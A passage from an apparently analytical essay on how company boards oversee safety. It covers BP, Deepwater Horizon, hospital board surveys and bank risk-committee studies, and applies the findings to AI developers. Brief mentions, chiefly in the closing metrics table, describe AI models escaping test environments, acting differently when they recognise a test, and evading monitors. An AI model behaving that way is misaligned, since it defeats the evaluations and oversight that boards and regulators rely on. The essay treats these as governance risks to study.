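More frequent reports of the injury rate would only have made the directors more confident. The panel found that the board had relied on management's presentations to monitor process safety, and that the company's view of its refineries' performance differed widely from their actual performance. The panel recommended separate measures of process safety and an outside expert who would report to the directors for at least five years. BP agreed and appointed an expert.

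Boeing made the same error in its monthly report in March 2019, twelve years after the panel explained it. Boeing still counts the injury rate, 1.54 in 2025, in the safety part of its bonus, though now alongside quality indicators that it developed with the FAA. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the share of ordinary users' harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. That share is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent could break out of its test environment.

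### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and millions of barrels of oil flowed into the sea. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

Hours before the blowout, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure readings indicated that it was not, but the people in charge accepted another explanation for the readings and carried on. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that many of the decisions that made the well more dangerous also saved time and money. It blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton.

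BP's directors could hardly have corrected a pressure reading that evening, but they could have asked how the company weighed cost against risk when it drilled, and who had the authority to stop work. The outside expert they had appointed was monitoring refineries. The board had followed up its last disaster carefully while the next one developed in a different part of the business. Boeing's committee may have done the same, concentrating on the design fault it inherited while an assembly fault developed.

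Transocean still judged safety by its injury rate after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. It told shareholders in 2011 that, by its statistics, the previous year had been its best ever for safety, and it paid its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

BP's case shows that a safety committee is not enough on its own. It does not show that the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many accidents BP would have had without it. The changes BP made after 2007 may have prevented another refinery explosion, but accident inquiries only cover accidents that happened.

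### What case histories cannot show

Investigators choose these cases, like the shuttle accidents, because something went terribly wrong. Suppose they study eight disasters and find that six of the companies had no safety committee and two had one. You can't tell from the eight inquiry reports alone whether committees help, because that also depends on how many companies had one overall. If 100 companies had a committee and 100 did not, 2% of the first group and 6% of the second had disasters. If only 20 had a committee and 180 did not, the rates are 10% and about 3%, and committees look harmful.

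Hindsight also distorts the picture. Readers who know about the crashes find it shocking that Boeing's directors spent five minutes on eight watch items, but many successful companies probably have similar agendas, and their minutes stay private. The shareholders' lawyers also searched hundreds of thousands of pages for the most damaging emails, and because the case settled, the directors never had to present their side in full.

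Inquiries are much better at tracing where a particular warning stopped. At Blue Bell, it stopped with managers who had the test results. At Boeing, it stopped with middle managers before the first crash, and after it with a chief executive whom the directors did not question. BP's directors saw an accurate injury rate, but it measured the wrong danger. A rule requiring managers to send the board their safety figures would have helped at Blue Bell and perhaps at Boeing, but not at BP, where the directors would have received the same injury rate.

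## Correlational studies: hospital boards and workplace injuries

Accident inquiries leave out organisations where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show whether attentive boards have better safety records. Hospitals offer a better comparison. Researchers have asked hundreds of hospitals whether their boards discuss quality of care, then compared the answers with how the hospitals treated their patients. These studies connect the information link with the outcomes link more directly than any other evidence about boards. But the researchers rarely observe the decisions in between, and an association does not prove that the board caused the better care.

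Hospitals have handled quality much as AI companies handle safety. *Responsibility for Quality Improvement and Patient Safety* (Goeschel, Wachter and Pronovost, 2010) describes boards that left quality to the medical staff and kept to finance and strategy.

### What the hospital surveys found

For *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed 922 chairs of American hospital boards, and 722 replied. Fewer than half rated quality as one of their top two priorities. Finance was a top priority for about three quarters of boards, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives*. O'Reilly (2009) reports that only 44% of boards used quality as one of their top two criteria for judging the chief executive.

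Jha and Epstein then compared hospitals that scored high and low on 19 recommended practices for treating three medical conditions. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review by Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), lists the differences. Boards of high-scoring hospitals were more likely to discuss quality at every meeting, as 63% of all the boards did. They were also more likely to spend at least 20% of their time on quality, have a quality committee, and regularly review a dashboard (a short display of the main indicators). If there were no real differences, chance would produce gaps this large at most about three times in a thousand. But the scores measure whether patients got the recommended treatment, not whether they survived.

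Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Board oversight of quality*, included deaths. They combined a survey of chief executives with data from 490 hospitals on 20 measures of recommended care, and with a mortality score that allows for how ill the patients were. A lower mortality score is better. The averages, as Parand and colleagues report them, include these:

| Board practice | Recommended care, with and without the practice | Mortality score, with and without the practice |
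|---|---|---|
| Quality is a specific item at board meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Board has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Board sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% and 80.3% | 6.6 and 7.9 |
| Executives' evaluation depends partly on quality | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
| Board hears about corrective action after harm to patients | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |
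| Directors receive education on quality | 82.8% and 81.9% | 7.0 and 6.9 |

Only the differences in the first four rows are statistically significant. The agenda item is closest to the proposal for AI companies and has the widest gaps in the table, with a mortality score about a quarter lower. Hospitals did better still when senior doctors took part in the board's quality committee, which lends some support to appointing specialists such as Paul Christiano to safety committees.

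The association between board engagement and hospital performance generally seems weaker in England, where Jha and colleagues later surveyed board chairs and received replies from 132 of 171. English boards had more expertise in quality and spent more of their time on it than American boards. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care* reports that 72% of English chairs considered patient safety or clinical effectiveness the top priority for oversight, compared with 31% of American chairs. The association may be weaker because attention to quality no longer distinguishes good hospitals from bad ones once most boards focus on it. The smaller sample also makes a modest association harder to detect.

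*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) used surveys from both countries to examine management as the link between boards and care. Hospitals with higher-rated boards had better management, and hospitals with better management gave better care. According to Relias Media, management scored 2.98 on average where the board was above the median and 2.70 where it was below. When a board's score was one standard deviation higher, the management score was about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. If both scores follow a bell curve, a hospital whose board scores higher than 84% of others would typically have management that scores higher than only about 62%.

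Boards that paid more attention to quality had managers who monitored it better, and boards that used quality metrics well had managers who were better at setting targets. This fits the idea that directors influence what managers do, and it is useful evidence on the decisions link. But boards also appoint chief executives, so a good board could have good managers even if it never discussed metrics.

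### Chairs who overrate their hospitals

Daley Ullem, Gandhi and colleagues (2018), in *Research Summary*, note that in the main American survey, chairs of low-performing hospitals often overrated their hospitals' quality, and their boards were less likely to review a dashboard regularly. English chairs also greatly overestimated their hospitals.

An agenda item would not necessarily correct this. If the directors of the invented AI company believe that stopping 91% of attacks is excellent, they can discuss the figure every quarter and remain complacent. They need a comparison, such as the safety team's target or a competitor's result. The dashboards that Jiang and colleagues linked to better care included national benchmarks.

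Overconfidence is also a problem for the research, because the surveys rely on chairs and chief executives to describe their own boards. Someone who overrates the hospital may overrate the board too.

### Why the association may mislead

Brown (2019), in *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, summarizes earlier research as finding a "generally small but significant positive association" between board engagement and quality. The studies behind that summary are fairly weak. Parand and colleagues found 19 studies of hospital managers and boards, of which only five used objective measures such as death rates. All but one used data from a single point in time, and only one of the quantitative studies reported adequate controls for other explanations.

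Good management is the most obvious other explanation. Suppose that discussing quality at board meetings has no effect on patients, and that 100 well-run hospitals have a mortality score of 6 while 100 badly run ones have a score of 9. Well-run hospitals tend to have orderly boards, so 90 of them have quality on the agenda, compared with 30 of the badly run ones. The 120 hospitals with the agenda item average 6.75, and the 80 without it average about 8.6. Differences in management alone would then produce a gap almost as large as the one Jiang and colleagues found. They adjusted the death rate for how ill patients were, but that would not remove this gap, because it comes from how the hospitals are run.

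A hospital's performance may also affect what its board discusses. Directors of a failing hospital may spend their meetings on a budget crisis or a regulator's demands, which leaves them less time to talk about quality than directors of a successful one. In Jiang and colleagues' data, hospitals whose boards heard about corrective action after harm had a slightly worse mortality score. The difference may be due to chance, but hospitals that harm more patients also have more corrective action to report.

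Testing many practices also risks finding correlations by chance. The Governance Institute compared 95 board practices with quality scores, using data from 540 boards that oversee 763 hospitals, and found that 27 practices correlated with better scores. Testing 95 practices unrelated to quality at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five significant results, and more if each practice were tested against several scores. Some of the 27 are probably flukes, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

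Surveys also don't show whether a board's discussion was serious or a ritual. Brown read a year of board and committee papers at eight Australian hospitals, interviewed 39 people and watched each quality committee meet. All eight hospitals reported regularly on quality. But at five of them, between 45% and 94% of the dashboard indicators came from agreements with the state government, and one quality director said these were not necessarily the ones "important for us". Few of the papers regularly included comparisons with other hospitals. Most of these boards would have received credit in a survey for reviewing a dashboard, which is the problem with formal structure that Meyer and Rowan described.

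### Attempts to change what boards do

A better test is to change some boards and compare them with others. In England, a programme called iQUASER tried to help hospital boards develop a quality strategy for their whole organisation. Between July 2014 and April 2015, directors completed a self-assessment, and a few from each board attended a workshop and follow-up sessions. *A Board Level Intervention to Develop Organisation-Wide Quality Improvement Strategies* (Capelas Barbosa, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the six participating organisations with six similar ones. Four of the participants improved their strategy, compared with two of the others. The programme cost an average of £23,496 per participating organisation.

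That requires few resources, but the evidence that it works is weak. If the programme had no effect and six of the twelve organisations were going to improve anyway, there would be about a 28% chance that at least four of those six were participants. The participants had also volunteered, and the researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

The six organisations' responses are more informative. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining organisational responses to a board-level quality improvement intervention*, found that two changed how they worked as intended and a third adapted the programme to its own needs. Two others took part only superficially, and the last used the programme mainly to prepare documents for an application to the government.

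The programme worked where directors had time to think and staff had time to carry out the plans. One hospital was in "special measures", which the regulator imposes on failing organisations, and had cut all its clinical governance posts to save money. Its chair said the programme would have been a priority only if it had helped the hospital leave special measures. This supports the idea that poor performance makes boards inattentive, as well as the reverse. At another hospital, the executives made the decisions before board meetings, and the medical director said "everything at the board is highly rehearsed". An AI company with a board like that could make safety a standing agenda item within a week, but doing so might have no effect.

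It is easier to change what directors read. A control chart is a graph that marks a number's normal range, so that readers do not mistake random variation for a trend. The National Health Service (NHS) in England gave hospital directors about 90 minutes of training in using these charts, and analysts a day. Kudrna, Bird and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, counted the charts in board papers at ten trained hospitals and ten similar untrained ones. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts at the trained hospitals, and from 0.6% to 1.2% at the others.

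This is decent evidence that a small effort can improve the information link, although two of the ten trained hospitals still used no control charts. The study did not examine directors' decisions or patients' health, but Kudrna and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which control charts were associated with fewer harmful outcomes of surgery. The hospitals that went for training were already using many more of these charts than the rest at the start, which shows how selection works.

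### Profit forecasts and injuries

Directors who look at a safety metric also look at the revenue forecast, and there is good evidence that pressure to meet forecasts is dangerous. Investors can punish a narrow miss severely. Shares in eBay fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which the accounting scholars Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel summarise their 2017 study.

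Caskey and Ozel matched workplace injury reports from 2002 to 2011 to the companies that owned each site. The sample was 35,350 "establishment-years" (one site's record for one year) from 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they sorted companies into four groups by how their profit per share compared with analysts' forecasts: those that beat forecasts by more than two cents, met them or beat them by up to two cents, just missed them, or missed them by a lot. Companies that barely meet or beat forecasts are the most likely to have strained to do so, by postponing spending or pushing staff harder.

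The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at sites whose owners met or just beat the forecast, compared with 3.69 in the other groups. After controls for other differences, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the periods of greatest pressure.

The study suggests two explanations:

- **Heavier workloads.** At the companies under pressure, a 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries than at the others. Staff who work faster may skip precautions, and staff who work longer get tired.
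- **Cuts in spending.** Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending per employee, which includes things like training and supervision. Where companies under pressure cut it unusually far, injuries rose.

The first effect looks too small to explain much of the gap, since output per employee would have to more than double to raise injuries by 12%. But output is a rough measure of how hard people work, and discretionary spending is a rough measure of safety budgets.

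This correlation is harder to explain away than the hospital ones. The most dangerous companies were those whose results fell between missing their forecasts by a lot and comfortably beating them. If bad management explained the injuries, the companies that missed by a lot should have been the most dangerous, and if booming demand explained them, it should have been the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts. The link was also weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance premiums more, and where companies relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. All three make injuries more costly or harder for managers to ignore.

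Caskey and Ozel's finding matters for any board that considers safety alongside revenue, although they did not study boards. Adding a safety metric to the agenda does not reduce the pressure to meet forecasts. In another study, described by UCLA Anderson Review, workplaces that managers could easily reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but the pattern reversed when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts. Attention from senior managers may therefore improve or worsen safety, depending on what they are worried about.

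At an AI company, the equivalent of a skipped precaution might be cutting testing short before a launch near the end of a quarter.

### Boards and workplace safety

Little research examines how directors themselves affect injuries. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, searched for everything written on the subject up to May 2017. They had to drop the question of how boards of companies with healthy employees differ from other boards, because no source addressed it. Of the 49 sources they found, 28 contained data, 16 only gave advice, and five gave advice that went far beyond their data. None tested how a board's activities change the number of people hurt.

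In one of those sources, 90% of board safety committee members were convinced that their committees strongly improved safety, but the study found no conclusive evidence that they did. The members may be right, but they are poor judges of the question, for the same reason that hospital chairs are poor judges of their hospitals. A British survey found that boards that delegated safety regarded it as less important, as purely operational, or as too different from their other work. An AI company might give roughly the same reasons for leaving safety to a technical team.

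Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviews 80 newer studies, from 2015 to 2025. It deals mostly with senior managers, and concludes that setting safety goals, visiting sites and monitoring indicators are consistently associated with better safety. Most of the studies are correlational. Some now link board composition to harm. For instance, airlines with younger directors had fewer accidents. Companies run by founders or owners had more injuries, which is a mild warning about Meta and xAI, since founders run both.

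Another result shows why a single correlation is weak evidence. Companies whose chief executives appeared greedier had fewer recorded safety failures. Moving from the bottom to the top of the middle half of the greed scale was associated with a 9.5% drop. The researchers suggest that selfish leaders take care to protect their reputations. But a case study of a mining disaster at Soma, in Turkey, blamed self-centred managers for putting production first.

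Only one of the 80 studies was a randomised trial, which tested health and safety training for owners and senior leaders of small businesses. Their companies' formal policies improved, but a year later employees did not report better safety leadership or a safer working climate. The researchers thought a year might have been too short to see a change. So far, though, the result fits the decoupling theory, which predicts that policies can improve without staff noticing a difference.

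### How far hospitals resemble AI companies

Like directors of AI companies, hospital directors are mostly part-time, oversee specialists who know far more than they do, and have to divide their attention between finance and quality. The differences mostly make a hospital board's job easier.

A hospital can often improve by giving more patients a treatment that doctors already know works. Its directors can ask why 20% of patients aren't getting the treatment without understanding how it works. AI developers don't have a comparable set of proven safeguards against their worst risks, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

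Hospitals also learn quickly whether they are succeeding. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and a death rate of 2% has about 200 deaths a year to study, and can compare itself with hundreds of similar hospitals. An AI company that has never caused a catastrophe has no such outcomes to study, and can compare itself with only a handful of rivals, which run different tests.

AI companies also face wider competition than hospitals do. A hospital that spends two months improving infection control is unlikely to lose its patients to a hospital in another city, but a model that launches two months late may lose customers all over the world. The people a hospital harms are usually its own patients, who can complain or sue, while an attacker using an AI model could harm people who have never heard of the company.

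The hospital findings therefore apply best to frequent, countable problems, such as a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice or an agent that exceeds its instructions. For rarer dangers, directors could still measure, as hospitals do, whether staff carry out the recommended steps, such as monitoring every test of a dangerous capability.

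## Natural experiments: banks, listing rules and executives' liability

The hospital studies could not show whether attentive boards caused better care or were just more common at well-managed hospitals. A natural experiment can help separate these explanations. A legislature, stock exchange or court changes a rule that affects only some organisations, and researchers then compare outcomes between those organisations and the rest. The organisations did not choose the change, so good management is less likely to explain any difference.

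Researchers have studied the effects of American rules that required banks to create risk committees and companies to appoint independent directors, and that exposed more executives to lawsuits. Most of these studies test whether a rule changed outcomes but give little evidence of what directors read or decided in between.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a law makes every large bank set up a risk committee. Some banks already have one, so the law changes nothing for them. These invented figures are bad loans per 1,000:

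| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that had to create a committee | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Banks that already had one | 34 | 26 | −8 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−2** |

The new committees prevented an estimated 2 bad loans per 1,000. Bad loans fell by 10 per 1,000 at the banks with new committees (first row), but they also fell by 8 at the other banks, perhaps because the economy recovered. Comparing the two groups only after the law would give an effect of 6, but a gap of 4 already existed before it. The method removes any lasting difference between the groups, including better management, because such a difference affects the figures both before and after the law.

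The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount (parallel trends). Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without it. If the first group's bad loans would have fallen by 10 anyway, the committees did not cause the fall.

### Committees that banks had to create

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the banking crisis of 2007–2008. The Act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee by July 2015. The committee had to be separate from other board committees, have an independent chair, meet at least once a quarter and include an expert in risk management. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer, an executive who reports to both the chief executive and the committee.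 Fan and Nguyen's proposal for compulsory AI safety committees is similar.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 banks that had no risk committee when the law passed with 38 that already had one. All 52 were above the $10 billion threshold. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. The study also measured tail risk (the average loss on the worst 5% of days in a year), the bank's estimated chance of defaulting within a year, and the size of its trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets).

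Share prices became much steadier after the law, both at the banks that had to create committees and at the banks that already had them. The improvement was slightly larger at the banks that already had committees, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who compared only the banks that had to create committees, before and after the law, would have concluded that it worked.

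The parallel trends assumption is doubtful. The two groups looked alike before the crisis, but risk rose more during it at the banks that already had committees. Risk at those banks then had further to fall, which could hide a benefit from the new committees at the other banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues still found no effect of the committees on share-price movements when they excluded 2008 and 2009, which makes a hidden benefit less likely.

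Their second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks on either side of the threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger one needs a committee. If committees reduce risk, a graph of risk against size should drop suddenly at $10 billion. The researchers looked at banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion and found no significant drop. The largest bank in that range could be more than five times the size of the smallest, so they had to adjust for size.

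The results for chief risk officers are less reliable because only four banks had to appoint one. Risk seemed to increase at those banks.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues' published article, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), again found no evidence that committees or chief risk officers affect risk. It extended the data to 2018 and added a measure of bad loans. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports results from 120 versions of the test. Having a committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in 83%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction. The 14% is well above that, but the versions share most of their data, so they are far from independent.

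These results make a large benefit unlikely, but 14 banks are too few to rule out a small one. The researchers could not tell from public filings whether a committee's members understood risk management, so some committees may have complied with the law in form only. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) reports that banks used the word "risk" twice as often in their proxy statements (the documents sent to shareholders before a vote) in 2015 as in 2005. The increase was no greater at the banks that had to change.

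The same law may have improved what boards learn about the accounts. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) found that financial reporting improved at banks that had to separate their audit committee from their risk committee. This is evidence for the information link, though accounts are easier to check than forecasts of danger.

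### A study that found lower risk

*Risk management committee and bank performance* (Jiang and Ji, 2023) also used the Dodd-Frank Act but reached the opposite conclusion, that setting up a risk committee reduced banks' risk and improved their loans and profits. Risk fell more where committees had more members, more independent members or more meetings.

Their method combines difference-in-differences with an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes whether a bank has a committee but doesn't otherwise affect its risk. Suppose a law raises the share of large banks with a committee from 40% to 90%, and the number of bad loans per 1,000 then falls by 5 more at large banks than at small ones. The law added committees at half of the large banks, so the estimated effect of having a committee is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 fewer bad loans per 1,000.

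This method works only if the law reduced bad loans through committees alone. The Dodd-Frank Act also introduced limits on some kinds of trading and stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a crisis. If those rules caused 4 of the 5-unit reduction in the example, a committee's real effect is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the method's estimate of 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 is five times too high.

Jiang and Ji's result could therefore include the effect of other parts of the Act. Balasubramanyan and colleagues' main comparison has less of this problem, because both of their groups were subject to the Act, so the effects of its other rules should largely cancel out. This makes their result more convincing on committees in particular, although Jiang and Ji may have detected a benefit that a comparison with only 14 affected banks would miss. The evidence that larger and busier committees bring extra benefit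 is weaker, because banks decide for themselves how often a committee meets beyond the legal minimum.

Findings on bank regulation more broadly are also mixed. Yilmaz (2023) found that some large banks' risk and profits rose after a 2018 law relaxed their supervision, which suggests that outside supervision had been holding risk down. But *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* found that complex banks made riskier loans after the 2010 Act. It suggests that their risk managers may have become weaker and less independent, even though the Act was meant to strengthen them.

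### Committees that banks chose

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) separates banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 from those that did so later, when the law required it. Risk did not fall at the banks that had to create one. Banks that had chosen to have one were safer in some respects, especially when the committee's members had relevant expertise.

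The detailed results are more mixed than that summary. Voluntary committees were associated with smaller losses on the worst days, but also with larger everyday share price movements and lower shareholder returns. Committees with expert members had better results. Bad loans, which averaged about 0.5%, were about 0.25 percentage points lower when half the members of a voluntary committee had expertise than when none did. These banks also earned more for the risk they took. However, an MBA was enough to count as expertise, which is a low bar.

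The result for banks that voluntarily created a risk committee could reflect the committee's effect or the kind of bank that chose to have one. These banks were larger and more complex and had less capital to absorb losses, so they had more reason to want a committee. Stulz and colleagues compared each bank with its own past, which removes lasting differences between banks. But a board that creates a risk committee may also replace the head of lending that year, and researchers could then mistake the new manager's effect for the committee's.

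It is also possible that committees help the banks that choose them and do little for the others. If so, requiring every bank to have one would do little for the average bank. A simple bank that mostly lends to local businesses, for example, can judge its risks from ordinary accounts, which its audit committee already checks.

The banking crisis gives some reason to doubt that the voluntary risk committees made banks safer. In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had a risk committee, and nearly all of them must have set one up voluntarily. In 2007 and 2008, these banks did no better than the other large banks on share-price movements, losses on the worst days or bad loans. A committee should be most useful in a crisis, so selection probably explains at least part of the later result.

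Stulz and colleagues doubt that a risk committee should be judged by whether it lowers risk. A board that trusts its risk figures may reasonably decide to take more risk, so their theory predicts no average reduction. Their 2021 working paper reported no reduction, and their 2026 article puts more emphasis on the distinction between voluntary and compulsory committees. Their argument makes sense for a bank that is paid to take risks with its shareholders' money. It is much less reassuring if an AI company's directors use a better risk metric to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

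### What the committees do with their time

The researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks in 2017. The chairs said they spoke to the chief risk officer between meetings without the chief executive present, and some met regulators in the same way. Even where the law had prompted a bank to create the committee, none of the chairs wanted to hand its work back to the audit committee.

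These accounts count against the simplest form of the decoupling theory, in which a compulsory committee only keeps minutes. But they are the chairs' opinions of their own committees, and chairs of hospital boards tend to overrate their hospitals. The average answer on how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5, which could mean either that managers proposed sensible policies or that directors seldom challenged them.

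Committees spent about 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for the next inspection. Stulz and colleagues conclude that compulsory tasks limited the committees' monitoring. This seems likely, but the evidence that committees ran out of time for new dangers is weaker. The researchers used two language models to analyze the transcripts. Among committees with clear evidence, one model classified 38% as having enough time for new issues, and the other classified 75% that way.

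Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), blames the design of the rules because it left directors working for shareholders. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's gamble succeeds, while the public bears part of the loss if the bank collapses. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have told risk committees to put the bank's safety first, or linked directors' pay to it. It did neither, and it has not held individual members accountable when they knowingly or recklessly failed to enforce risk limits.

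Silicon Valley Bank had one of these committees when it collapsed in 2023. Its members had tolerated breaches of internal risk limits and approved deals that made the bank more vulnerable to rising interest rates. The collapse cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. Like the accident inquiries, this case was chosen because it ended badly, but it shows that directors can learn about a breach and let it continue.

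### Independent directors and injuries

The strongest evidence that changing a board can reduce harm comes from workplaces. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent of management. The rules, which did not mention safety, also required the audit, pay and nominations committees to be entirely independent.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* summarises a study by the finance scholars Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, who used injury records from 1996 to 2008. According to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*, 88 of the 377 companies in the sample had to change their boards. Those 88 companies controlled nearly 1,600 sites, and the others more than 4,100.

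Injuries and illnesses at the affected companies fell by about 9% of the average rate, relative to the other companies. The chance that a site broke federal safety rules fell by 17%. The second result is useful because inspectors identify violations, whereas companies count their own injuries and might count fewer.

This study also has some evidence on the decisions link, because after the change the affected companies spent more on safety relative to their sales and assets, and were more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay. Guo and Wang think managers had been spending less on safety than shareholders would have wanted. Independent directors depend more on shareholders' approval for their careers, so they had more reason to correct this. The effect was larger at companies with more media coverage and a higher risk of lawsuits from employees, which fits that explanation.

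The main weakness is that the two groups were very different before the rules, when the affected companies had about 4.4 more injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap, but this gap might have narrowed even without the rules, because companies with bad records have more easy improvements to make and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. Congress also tightened other rules on company boards and accounts at about the same time, and these may have affected the two groups differently.

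### Executives' personal liability

In January 2009 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors do, including the duty of oversight. The case concerned the failed sale of a company called First Niles Financial and did not involve safety, so the judges were not responding to a change in injury rates.

*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared sites owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar sites in the same industries owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. Injury rates in the two groups followed similar paths before the ruling. Afterwards, the Delaware group's rate fell by 0.64 injuries per 100 full-time workers relative to the other group, or 7.8% of the average rate. Severe injuries, which keep workers off work or restrict their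 duties, fell by 10.5%.

The results support the view that liability caused the fall. The ruling added nothing to the duties of executives who were already directors, and Delaware companies with at least one executive responsible for risk on the board showed no significant change. The fall was larger where those executives were paid more relative to the chief executive, which is a rough sign of their power. It was also larger at companies that already had a company-wide system for managing risk. Personal liability may have given executives a reason to enforce existing rules.

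Companies with little money to spare improved less, so liability seems to work better when an executive can afford to fix the problem.

The injury data end in 2011, only two years after the year of the ruling, and the period includes a financial crisis. Shen and colleagues found no sign that the crisis had affected Delaware companies differently. In a separate set of safety ratings that runs to 2014, the improvement lasted four years. Executives who fear lawsuits may also record fewer injuries instead of preventing them, which is harder to rule out. However, serious injuries are more difficult to hide than minor ones, and they fell proportionally more.

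### What carries over to AI companies

The bank studies and the workplace studies also measure different kinds of harm, so comparing them doesn't show that independence and liability work but committees don't. Injuries usually cost shareholders money. Shen and colleagues cite research in which a rise of one standard deviation in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. A director who cares only about shareholders therefore has a reason to prevent injuries, but may welcome a risky loan if the public would bear much of the loss.

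Independent directors might therefore make an AI company spend more on preventing its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, because such advice can lose the company customers and bring lawsuits. They may do little about a model that helps somebody attack a power grid, which is closer to the banking case. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, address this problem more directly than the 2003 listing rules did.

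Ownership also matters. Guo and Wang found the improvement mainly at companies with more long-term investors who cared about employees. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are the most influential investors at Meta and SpaceX, respectively.

The liability ruling applies to executives at any company incorporated in Delaware, including AI developers. It suggests that a frontier safety framework would have more effect if a named executive were personally liable for ignoring it. But executives at an ordinary company see injuries every year and can expect a lawsuit if they neglect the problem. An AI executive may reasonably think a catastrophe is unlikely while they hold the job, and so worry less about being sued over one.

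The evidence for expertise is the weakest of the four, because it comes from banks that chose whether to have a committee and who sat on it. Among banks that were required to have a committee, those with more expertise on it had higher loan losses. AI companies should still want directors who can judge a safety test, but the bank studies are not a strong reason to expect that such directors will reduce accidents.

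A law requiring AI safety committees would mainly affect companies that have not chosen to have one. The bank studies suggest that such a law would do little by itself. They may understate the effect, because some banks had no committee because their business was simple, which is not true of any developer of the most capable models. Legislators who want to try such a law could at least avoid filling the committee's agenda with compliance work, since a committee that meets for four hours a quarter and spends 54% of that time on regulation has less than two hours left for everything else.

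## What risk metrics can tell a board, and what tying pay to them does

A committee with less than two hours a quarter for topics other than regulation can study only a few metrics, so the choice of metrics matters. That choice mainly affects the information link, while tying pay to the metrics is an attempt to strengthen the decisions link. There is very little evidence that either has reduced accidents at AI companies.

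### Candidates for the page beside the revenue forecast

| Metric | What directors could learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results against danger thresholds | Whether the model may now be capable of serious harm | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Incidents and near misses | What has already gone wrong | A rise may mean more faults or more honest reporting |
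| Share of model activity monitored | Where misconduct could go unnoticed | Monitors can cover everything and still miss things |
| Time to respond to an alert | Whether staff can stop a dangerous run | It leaves out problems that never set off an alert |
| Overdue safety work | Which promised fixes are late | Managers can extend the deadlines |
| Computing power spent on safety | Whether safety teams get what the company promised | It measures effort, and managers can relabel other work as safety |

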